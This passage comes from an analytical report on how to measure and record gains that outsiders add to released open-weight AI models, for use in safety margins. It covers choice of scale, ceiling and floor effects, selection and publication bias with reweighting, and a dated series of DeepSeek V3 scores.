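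### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose enhancements lift one model from 5% to 30% on a test and another from 60% to 85%. Both gain 25 percentage points, but the first now solves six times as many problems as before, while the second solves less than half as many again. Log-odds separate the two cases. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, is their natural logarithm:

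logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

- From 5% to 30%: −0.847 − (−2.944) = 2.10
- From 60% to 85%: 1.735 − 0.405 = 1.33

The first gain multiplies the odds by 8.1 and the second by 3.8. A third model that goes from 85% to 98% gains 13 percentage points and multiplies its odds by 8.6, a gain of 2.16 in log-odds. Its gain is the smallest of the three in percentage points but the largest in log-odds.

The scales also give different upper bounds when the analyst adds a margin to a new model's score. If the margin is the first gain and the new model scores 90%, adding it in percentage points gives an impossible bound of 115%, while adding it in log-odds gives 98.7%. If the new model scores 10%, the bounds are 35% in percentage points and 47.5% in log-odds, so log-odds are the more cautious choice for a weak model.

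Log-odds need a correction on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A rise from 30% to 45% is a gain of 0.65 in raw log-odds. As a share of the range above chance, the same rise is from 6.7% to 26.7%, a gain of 1.63 in log-odds.

Scales of this kind are already in use. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, rates AI agents on a scale with ten points per logit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tracks cyber capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a lead of 400 points on that scale means a tenfold higher probability of solving a task. On a standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead means tenfold higher odds, which is close to a tenfold higher probability only if success remains rare.

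### Ceilings and floors

The index behind the four-month lag of open-weight models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assumes an S-shaped curve for every test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

logit(expected score) = α(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around D. For ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, D is 145.4 and α is 0.21. On that curve, the same ten-point gain in capability looks very different depending on where the model starts:

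| Capability before and after | Expected score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 130 | 0.5% to 3.8% | 3 |
| 140 to 150 | 25% to 72% | 47 |
| 160 to 170 | 95.5% to 99.4% | 4 |

In theory, log-odds undo the distortion, because each row is a gain of 2.1, but a test with a limited number of questions measures them less precisely near the ceiling. With n questions and a score of p, the standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which for 100 questions is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.7 at 98%. A perfect score has no finite logit. Epoch AI replaces it with 0.999, which is 6.9 in log-odds, but 0.99 would give 4.6, so the size of the gain would depend on the replacement chosen. It is better to record a gain that ends at the ceiling as "at least" the last value the test could measure.

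Tests of dangerous capabilities now have this problem too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

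ExploitBench shows how a floor in scoring can hide differences between models. It measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, never reached the last stage, which gives an attacker full control of the target. If only that stage counted, both would score zero, and so would an enhanced version that came much closer but still fell short. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scores 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scores 24.4%.

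Floor effects are misleading before release, because a score of zero looks reassuring whether the model is far from success or one step away. Ceiling effects cut off the largest gains, which determine a 95% margin.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training computation as a common currency. Their definition has four steps:

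1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with computation C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p\*.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The estimates all come from results in other papers, with no new experiments. Most compare a small enhanced model with a larger plain one that it beat. The ratio of their training computation is then a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from using tools was more than about 20-fold.

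Where no such pair existed, they interpolated or extrapolated. In one paper, training a second model to check mathematical solutions step by step, instead of checking only the answers, added 8 percentage points. About 200 times more pretraining added 20 points in the same paper. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

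Most of the enhancements they surveyed came out above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training computation. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Enhancement | Largest gain | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 (facts, arithmetic, dates) | none in translation |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | 43 on one text collection | almost none on two others |
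| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on SuperGLUE | about 2 on two other tests |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | more than 67 on two hard mathematics and science tests | about 5 on two easier ones |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 in human preference | none on many language tests |

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the measure. A large gain may only mean that extra training does little for that test, since this makes C′ enormous. When they fitted straight lines to the Minerva results with majority voting (the model submits its most common answer), the gains on four tests ranged from 6 to 1,200,000, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high. Developers choose which test results to publish, and the survey kept the highest estimate for each test unless there was a reason to reject it.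 The measure is meaningless for many agent tasks, because no amount of pretraining would let a language model alone do them.

The best reason for caution is their second estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The first estimates were more than 9 on many tests, but they came from a family of models whose largest member was undertrained for its size. With another family, the estimates on seven tests fell to between 1.2 and 2. The estimate on the eighth was 0.05, which would mean that the prompt did harm, but this figure is meaningless because the larger model happened to score worse than the smaller one.

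High estimates have been repeated without these caveats. Goemans and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a factor of 1,000 in pretraining. This figure presumably comes from the Minerva estimate of 1,700 for fine-tuning on the MATH test, but the direct comparison between models supports only "more than 67".

Each of the survey's figures describes one technique on models from 2023 or earlier, and none is a forecast error, since nobody had predicted the gains. The figures show that a cheap technique could produce an order-of-magnitude gain on a suitable task. They are a poor guide to how much outsiders can improve a model released in 2026, because developers now apply many of these techniques themselves before launch.

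### Newer estimates on the same scale

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training computation of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successor, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, they estimated about 9 times as much. Across the models and tests they tried, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

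The bounded curve improves on a straight line, but the other difficulties remain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the tests with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Part of the effect came from longer answers, not from the training, and the analysts had to guess which models shared a base. They also lacked the data to fit a good curve for Qwen or DeepSeek, two of the most important open-weight families.

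Controlled experiments would help put gains from different models on a common scale, and some now exist. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute separately, and derives a scaling law for how pretraining compute changes the learning curve of reinforcement learning. If the benefit of post-training depends on the base model in this way, a gain measured on a small model needs adjusting before it is recorded alongside a gain measured on a large one.

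The conversion into computation adds its own uncertainty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, relate capability to the natural logarithm of training computation with a slope k, so that

compute-equivalent gain = exp(gain in capability / k)

They estimated k from three generations of Llama models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. A gain of 0.55 on their original scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, therefore corresponds to 21, 16 or 98 times as much computation, depending on the generation. The factor also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, ten times as much computation goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond and 17 more on MATH Level 5. By those trends, a 25-point gain corresponds to about 120 times as much computation on GPQA Diamond and 30 times as much on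 MATH Level 5.

### Index points and task lengths

An aggregate index avoids the detour through computation. Rearranging Epoch AI's formula gives

gain in capability = gain in log-odds / α

The division is necessary because log-odds are not comparable across tests either. A gain of 2.10 in log-odds corresponds to 10 ECI points on ARC-AGI but 26 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08.

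The index has several drawbacks for measuring what outsiders add to a released model. It needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and people who modify a model rarely publish that many. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable in their field, and that any model's value can shift when new data arrive. The intervals are also wide. In May 2026, Epoch AI put gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, with an interval from 135.3 to 148.0. The same data list GPT-5.2 at 153.72 for every reasoning setting from low to extra high, so the index in that form cannot show gains from more computation per answer.

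Task length is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes estimating how long each task takes a human expert, fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Gains on this scale are ratios. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied this method to hacking tasks. With the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the result rose by a factor of 3.4, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when the token budget increased from two million to ten million (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

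The measurement is least precise for the strongest models. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. A gain like the one Lyptus found would be too small to detect with an interval that spans a factor of 13. METR also warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

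### Mild in logarithms, extreme in multipliers

Compute-equivalent gains and task lengths are both ratios, which an analyst can record directly or as logarithms. The choice can change whether a forecast range looks symmetrical. MIRI's December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, puts the expected yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability at a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That fall includes fresh pretraining, so it is not a gain in the sense used here. In base-10 logarithms the range is symmetrical, at 1.3 plus or minus 1, but as multipliers the upper end is 180 above the central value and the lower end is 18 below it.

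The twelve invented errors follow the same pattern. The largest has a logarithm of 1.6, which is 36% of the sum of the logarithms. As a multiplier, it is 40, which is 63% of the sum of the multipliers. It raises the mean multiplier to 5.3 but leaves the median at 1.8.

A margin based on ranks is the same on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order, but a margin that assumes normal errors depends on the scale. Applied to the logarithms, the formula gave a 95% bound of a factor of 12. Applied to the multipliers, it gives 5.3 + 1.645 × 10.5, or about 23. It also gives a lower bound of −12, which is impossible for a ratio and a good reason to prefer logarithms here. But a histogram of logarithms can look regular even when the rare cases are very large, and twelve errors may be too few to reveal a heavy tail.

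### Do general gains carry over to dangerous capabilities?

Most published scores come from general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, while a safety margin concerns capabilities such as designing pathogens or breaking into networks. If gains on general tests were correlated with gains on tests of these capabilities, including the general scores could make the record much longer.

There is some evidence that different measures of capability move together. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number, which comes from general benchmarks, predicts the logarithm of METR's task lengths well (R² of 0.85). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to METR's 4.2 months for software engineering. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*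 estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lag the frontier by four to seven months, which is of the same order as the four-month lag of open-weight models on the ECI.

Models can still differ greatly in what they can do when the lag is similar. On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The US models also gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases where Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder nevertheless describes these results as consistent with AISI's estimate of the lag.

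The more serious objection is that all of this evidence compares different models. More pretraining improves almost everything, so models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at hacking. But an enhancement that makes one set of weights better at mathematics may not make the same weights better at hacking. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements help only in a narrow domain. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss likewise helped far more in biology than in cybersecurity, although OpenAI used a separate run for each domain.

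The objection seems strong enough to rule out carrying a general margin over unchanged. If the gain on a dangerous-capability test is a + b × (general gain) + r, where r is the part that general tests don't predict, then

Var(dangerous gain) = b² × Var(general gain) + Var(r)

Using the general margin unchanged assumes that a is 0, b is 1 and r is always zero. Even if a is 0 and b is 1, the true spread is 41% wider when r varies as much as the general gain. Estimating a, b and r requires a set of models with both kinds of gain measured on the same weights, and no one appears to have published one. Until someone does, general gains can help in choosing which enhancements to try on a dangerous-capability test, but they belong in a separate record.

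### What the record should state about scale

A record of a capability gain should first give the raw scores before and after, because readers can convert them to another scale later but can't recover them from a published multiplier. It should also give the number of questions, the score expected from guessing, and the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% if the answer key contains errors.

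If the record gives a converted value, it also has to give the formula and the constants, such as α or k, with their uncertainty. For an index, it needs the version date. For a compute-equivalent gain, it needs the comparison family of models and whether the figure is an estimate or a lower bound. The record also has to mark gains that start at a test's floor or end at its ceiling, because averaging them with other gains treats a limit of the test as a property of the model.

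For pooling, log-odds on the same questions are the most defensible main scale as long as scores stay between roughly 10% and 90%. If the tests differ, the analyst should also divide by the slope. The analyst should then repeat the calculation on a second scale. For example, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, measures how far the systems in those papers trail the frontier on the ECI, then repeats the analysis on two other scales. On those scales, it replaces its threshold of 12 ECI points with the values at the same percentile, 94.7 and 5.0. The two main results it rechecked this way kept the same direction. A margin needs a stricter check, so the analyst should convert the bound from each scale back into an expected score on the test that matters and report the higher one if they disagree.

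## Which cases enter the record, and how does that bias the margin?

Even when every gain is measured on a sound scale, the margin depends on which gains the analyst has heard about. If a thousand people try to improve one model, the analyst should record the best result, because realised capability is defined by the best result and any user may find the same method. But if developers release a thousand models and the analyst records only those whose improvement attracted attention, selection bias makes the record unrepresentative of open-weight releases in general.

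### The best of many attempts

Suppose attempts to improve a model produce scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N independent attempts stays below x only if all of them do, so

P(best ≤ x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)^N

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected best score is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 4, that is 56, 60 and 63 points.

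Popular models therefore look more improvable than neglected ones even when they aren't. In this example, a model that draws 1,000 attempts ends up about 7 points ahead of an identical model that draws 10. A margin built from popular models suits a new release that will be about as popular. It is too large for an obscure release and too small for one that draws far more attempts than any model in the record. The record should include at least a rough count of attempts, such as the number of public fine-tunes.

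Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) report in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on the site, found that popular ones had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to code and papers. This is only an association, but it suggests that popularity reflects more than the quality of the weights.

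Kahana and colleagues also supply something close to a real set of attempts. They took four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 and tested more than 2,000 public variants of them, including both full fine-tunes and adapters (small sets of add-on weights). On 500 school mathematics problems, the best little-used variant of each model compared with the popular version as follows:

| Released model | Variants tested | Popular version | Best little-used variant | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
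|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 83.5% | 89.0% | 5.5 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 89.7% | 92.1% | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 40.6% | 80.7% | 40.1 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 83.2% | 96.0% | 12.8 | 1.58 |

Mistral-7B had the fewest tested variants and the largest gain, so the number of attempts far from fully explains the gains. The variants' scores also don't follow a normal distribution. Across all five tests in the study, the average variant scored 11 to 18 points below the best official version, because most uploads are poor or broken. The relevant N is the number of competent attempts, which is much smaller than the number of uploads.

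Some of the gains in the table may also be due to luck. The 2.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is about two standard errors of a score on 500 questions, so picking the best of 650 variants could account for much of it. Retesting the winning variant on fresh questions would remove most of the luck from the measured gain while keeping the real improvement.

Developers also choose the best-scoring variant before release, which makes the estimate too high and the later error too small. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates private testing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release.

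No standard correction exists for this, because outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried or how correlated their scores are. If the scores have correlation ρ, the expected lift is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. For one family of models, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* gives a correlation of 0.46 when the researchers resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. With 27 variants, luck would add about 1.5 standard deviations at the lower correlation and 0.6 at the higher.

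### How cases go missing

The most familiar bias comes from publicity, because teams are more likely to write a paper about a large improvement to a model than about an attempt that got nowhere. A record compiled from papers and announcements therefore contains too many large gains, which makes the margin too large.

A model that nobody works on after its release has no later score. Leaving such models out of the record makes the margin too large for a typical model. Entering them with a gain of zero treats a lack of effort as a lack of potential, which makes the margin too small for any model that people do work on.

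The record may omit improvements that somebody has already made to a model. Kahana and colleagues identified the best variant of each of four models on each of five tests and on the combined score, giving 24 in all. Nineteen had no performance documentation, and three had documentation only for unrelated tests in South-East Asian languages. An analyst searching for published scores would have missed at least 22 of the 24. These omissions make the margin too small, because the recorded score is lower than the one the released weights had already reached.

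Secrecy biases the record in the same direction. A company may keep a good fine-tune for its own products, and a criminal group has no reason to announce one. A responsible researcher who raises a model's score on a test of pathogen design may not publish the result. Gains in dangerous capabilities are probably withheld much more often than gains in mathematics, so the record is likely to be most incomplete where a safety margin most depends on it.

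Evaluators also drop a test once models approach its ceiling, which removes the largest gains from the record and again makes the margin too small. Public sources of comparable scores can close too. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which had scored thousands of open-weight models the same way, stopped in March 2025. To cover later releases in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had to test some 2,400 models themselves (the Proteus-2k sample). They warn that if an underrepresented kind of post-training consistently does better, the true limit could be higher than their estimate from the observed models.

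Finally, a release enters the record only if somebody stated an estimate beforehand. Developers who do so are probably more careful than average, so their errors would give too small a margin for a less careful developer. Cases with too short a follow-up also make the margin too small.

There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. For mathematics and coding, publicity may well be the strongest filter, making the margin too large. For biology and hacking, secrecy could easily outweigh publicity and make the margin too small.

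### What was the denominator?

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B in September 2024. Fifteen months later, *AgentMath* (2025) reported a version of it that uses tools and averages 79.8% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The base model predates the competition, so the original weights are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Other attempts on the same model show how unusual this result is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested many of them under one protocol, without tools. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.3% on the same competition. Eight outside attempts scored 4.3%, 14.0%, 15.7%, 18.0%, 21.0%, 26.0%, 35.5% and 41.0%. (The two papers disagree about whether the 35.5% model started from Qwen2.5-7B or from its mathematics variant.) Relative to Alibaba's 7.3%, the median gain among the eight is about 12 points,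 the largest is 34, and AgentMath's is 72.5.

If AgentMath's score holds up, 79.8% is the right entry for this model at fifteen months. The weaker attempts don't lower that entry, though they show that most teams get much less than the maximum. The gain is less certain, because neither paper gives a score for the original weights with the same tools. SimpleTIR-7B, which also uses tools and was built from the same base, reached only 30.9%, so tools alone don't explain the result.

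For a margin, though, the relevant denominator is the number of comparable *releases* that received this much effort. AgentMath worked on two base models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. We don't know how many other models of that generation would have improved as much, and Qwen's large gain is on record partly because Qwen is popular among researchers. The choice of test also matters. The same AgentMath model averages 35.1% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems.

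A re-test did not confirm some of the gains publicised for fine-tunes of a smaller DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The developers of Open-RS, a group of three of these fine-tunes, had reported improvements of 10–15% on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They tested nine variants in all, and on the 2024 AIME the differences from the original model ranged from −4.3 to +8.3 points. Only one variant, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across tests. Two of the nine aimed for shorter answers rather than higher accuracy, so the fair count is perhaps one success in seven.

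The original reports were vulnerable to chance because the tests are small. The 2024 AIME set has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores for the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Selective reporting adds to the problem. OpenThinker2 beat its predecessor by 22.5 points on the 2024 AIME but scored lower on three other tests, which Hochlehnert and colleagues note were left out of its developers' announcement.

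### Weighting the twelve errors

If an analyst knows how likely each case was to enter the record, weights can undo the selection. A case with probability π of being recorded gets the weight 1/π, because it stands for itself and for the similar cases that went missing. The corrected mean is

Σ(dᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

where dᵢ is the forecast error of case i. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter, since a common factor cancels.

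In the invented record of twelve errors, three are 0.5 or more (0.5, 0.8 and 1.6). Suppose errors of this size are three times as likely to be recorded as smaller ones. Each of the nine smaller errors keeps a weight of 1 and each of the three large ones gets 1/3, so the total weight is 10.

- The share of large errors falls from 3/12, or 25%, to 1/10, or 10%.
- The small errors sum to 1.5 and the large ones to 2.9, so the mean falls from 4.4/12 = 0.37 to (1.5 + 2.9/3)/10 = 0.25.

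A weighted quantile is just as easy to calculate, but it is a little misleading because it omits the new forecast's error, which also has to be ranked. Errors up to 0.8 carry 96.7% of the weight, so a margin of 0.8 appears to be enough for 95%.

Put the new error among the past ones to make thirteen. Without selection, each of the thirteen values is equally likely to be the new one. With selection, a large value is three times as likely to have come through the filter, so it is only a third as likely as a small value to be the new, unfiltered one. If the new error is the largest, the thirteen values include nine small ones with weight 1 and four large ones with weight 1/3. The probability that it exceeds 1.6 is then

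(1/3) / (9 + 4/3) = 1/31, or 3.2%

By the same reasoning, the probability that it exceeds 0.8 is 2/31, or 6.5%. This is more than 5%, so the 95% margin is 1.6 rather than 0.8. The twelve-error record supported no 95% margin without weights, so this margin depends on the assumption about selection.

The whole improvement depends on the factor of three. For a general factor f, the chance of exceeding 1.6 is 1/(9f + 4):

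| Assumed factor f | Share of errors of 0.5 or more | Mean error | Chance that the next error exceeds 1.6 | Smallest recorded error usable as a 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (large errors go missing) | 50% | 0.57 | 14.3% | none |
| 1 (no selection) | 25% | 0.37 | 7.7% | none |
| 3 | 10% | 0.25 | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.22 | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.19 | 1.1% | 0.5 |

If the assumed likelihood of recording a large error rises from 3 to 10 times that of a small one, the margin falls from a 40-fold allowance in training computation to a threefold one. If an analyst assumes a factor of 10 when there is no selection, the next error will exceed the published 95% margin 23% of the time. If secrecy has in fact made large errors a third as likely to be recorded as small ones, the next error will exceed that margin 43% of the time.

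The method also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being recorded. If a state laboratory never publishes its results, no recorded case can represent them, and reweighting the recorded cases doesn't help.

### Can the data reveal the factor?

The twelve errors alone cannot. If q is the true share of large errors, selection multiplies their odds by f:

recorded odds = f × q/(1 − q)

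The recorded odds are 3 to 9. These odds are consistent with a factor f of 1 and a true share q of 25%, a factor of 3 and a share of 10%, or a factor of 9 and a share of 3.6%. More cases of the same kind would measure the recorded odds more precisely but would not separate f from q.

A short record makes this worse. Three large errors out of twelve are compatible with a recorded share anywhere from 5.5% to 57% (an exact 95% interval). Even if the analyst knew that the true share was 10%, the factor could be anything from about 0.5 to 12, so they could not be sure whether selection had raised or lowered the share of large errors.

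Statisticians have studied the same problem in medicine, psychology and economics, where journals prefer striking results. Their selection models have two parts. One describes the results that would exist without any filter, and the other describes how the chance of publication depends on the result. If g(x) is the unfiltered density and p(x) the chance of publication, the published results have the density

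p(x)g(x) / ∫p(t)g(t)dt

Vevea and Hedges (1995), in *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size*, let the probability of publication, q, depend on statistical significance and estimate it together with the distribution of unfiltered results, f, by maximum likelihood. Such a model separates f from q by assuming a shape for the unfiltered results, usually a normal distribution of true effects. If the record has more large values than that shape allows, the model attributes the excess to selection.

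Assuming a shape for the unfiltered distribution is risky for capability gains, because a heavy-tailed distribution would produce an excess of large values even without selection. *Estimating Effect Size Under Publication Bias* (Hedges and Vevea, 1996) tested the correction in simulations. The corrected means were generally much less biased than the uncorrected ones, even when the assumed shape was wrong. But when the shape was wrong and there was no selection, the test for selection gave false alarms at up to ten times its nominal rate. The correction also made the estimates more variable, so it reduced the overall error only when selection was substantial.

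Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, avoid assuming a shape for the true effects by using replications. Suppose that researchers repeat every published experiment and always report the outcome. Without selection, a result of 10 followed by a result of 2 should be as common as a 2 followed by a 10. If the first order turns up three times as often, results of 10 are three times as likely to be published. In general,

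(frequency of b, then a) / (frequency of a, then b) = p(b)/p(a)

Re-tests like those of Hochlehnert and colleagues could supply such pairs for AI. The method requires that re-testers not choose cases by their expected outcome and that both large and small gains be published. It estimates only relative publication probabilities, so it could show that large gains are over-represented but not how many results are missing. It does not cover releases that nobody has tried to improve.

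Andrews and Kasy's other method needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that precision is unrelated to the true effect. That assumption looks doubtful for AI because some of the smallest tests, such as the AIME, are also hard ones on which reasoning training can produce very large gains.

Estimates of publication bias in other fields vary widely. Andrews and Kasy found that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones in experimental economics and psychology. In studies of the minimum wage, significant findings of job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, examined 58 large collections of studies and estimated an average factor of only 1.17 for significant positive results, with a 95th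 percentile of 3.51. A factor of three is therefore plausible given other fields, but these estimates are for selection by statistical significance in journals, not selection by the size of gains in AI models.

Mathur and VanderWeele suggest that the average was so low because the collections included results that papers report but don't emphasise. Their evidence is preliminary, but the remedy takes little work. An analyst collecting AI gains should take every score from a paper's comparison tables, including those of competing models that did badly.

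*Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000) concludes that correction is impossible without untestable assumptions, so these models are best used to try a range of factors. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, recommend the same after an extensive simulation study. Mathur and VanderWeele instead calculate how strong the selection must be to change the conclusion. For the twelve errors, 1/(9f + 4) is at most 5% when the factor f is at least 1.8. The claim that 1.6 is a 95% margin therefore requires large errors to be at least 1.8 times as likely to be recorded as small ones. That may be true for mathematics scores, but it seems unwise to rely on it for tests of dangerous capabilities, because secrecy may push the factor below 1.

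### Re-testing a random sample

The better remedy is to control how cases enter the record. The analyst first fixes a sampling frame, a list of eligible releases such as every open-weight language model released in 2025 and trained with more than a set amount of compute. Eligibility must depend only on facts known on the day of release. A rule based on downloads a year later would reintroduce selection bias, because a successful fine-tune can make the original model popular.

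The analyst then draws releases from the list at random and measures what each can now do. Because the analyst sets the probabilities of inclusion, any weights are known. Kahana and colleagues went partway towards this in their study of hidden variants. For each model, they set out to test the 300 most popular fine-tunes plus 100 random ones, and did the same for adapters, though many variants failed to run.

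They also found a way to search with far fewer answers. They test all variants on the same small set of questions, keep the best 100, and then test fewer variants on more questions in each later round. With an average of 50 questions per variant, the search picked a variant whose average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the model. For the 650 variants of Qwen2.5-7B, that is 32,500 answers instead of the 1.6 million needed to run the full set of questions.

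Such a search finds only what outsiders have already uploaded, so a neglected model would still look as if it could not be improved. To correct for this, the testers could also spend the same fixed budget trying to improve each sampled model themselves. That would show how much the models differ under equal effort, but it would still miss what a larger or more secretive group could achieve.

A random sample has to be fairly large to reveal selection. If the true share of large errors is 10%, a sample of twelve will contain none 28% of the time. With forty releases, an analyst could conclude that the share is above 10% if eight or more have large errors. This rule would be wrong about 4% of the time if the share were exactly 10%, and it would detect the higher share 82% of the time if the share were 25%. Re-testing forty releases is a lot of work, but it can start now for releases that are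 already a year old and have a recorded release score.

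## How does the gain grow with time since release?

Re-testing year-old releases would give a margin for only the first twelve months after release. People can keep modifying a model for much longer, so the analyst also needs to know how the gain grows with the model's age. The few existing series of dated scores show large gains at irregular intervals, and none is long enough to show when the gains stop.

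### The best result so far

For one released model, let s(t) be the score of a version that became public t months after release, with s(0) as the release score. The gain at horizon h is

G(h) = (highest s(t) for t between 0 and h) − s(0)

Like realised capability itself, this curve cannot fall as long as the released weights and the test stay the same. If it dips, the analyst has mixed two tests or two scoring methods, or somebody has withdrawn a result.

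Because the curve keeps only the highest score so far, noise pushes it upward. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on the 2025 AIME. The first run scored 50.0%, the second 56.7%, the fourth 63.3% and the ninth 70.0%, each a new record. An analyst who mistook these runs for successive fine-tunes would see a gain of 20 points, although the model had not changed and its average over 25 runs was about 56%. Each score used for the curve should therefore be an average over many runs.

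A fixed test can also become easier over time. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that temporal effects can inflate the scores of pretrained models, and leaked questions would also inflate the scores of fine-tunes.

### One base model at several dates

DeepSeek's V3 base model gives an unusually good series because the company published the weights and then post-trained the same base several times. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* confirms that the reasoning model R1 uses this base. The release dates come from DeepSeek (2025). The scores are DeepSeek's own. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* republishes those for the original V3, and NVIDIA republished those for the two R1 versions.

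| Version | Months after V3 | AIME 2024 | Best so far | GPQA Diamond (science) | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 0 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| R1 | 0.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| V3-0324 | 2.9 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| R1-0528 | 5.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| V3.1, thinking mode | 7.8 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 |

Three quarters of the gain in mathematics came within 25 days of V3's release. An estimate equal to V3's release score would have been 40 points too low by the end of January. DeepSeek was in a good position to know this, because it was already working on reasoning models when V3 came out. It had released R1-Lite five weeks earlier, on 20 November 2024.

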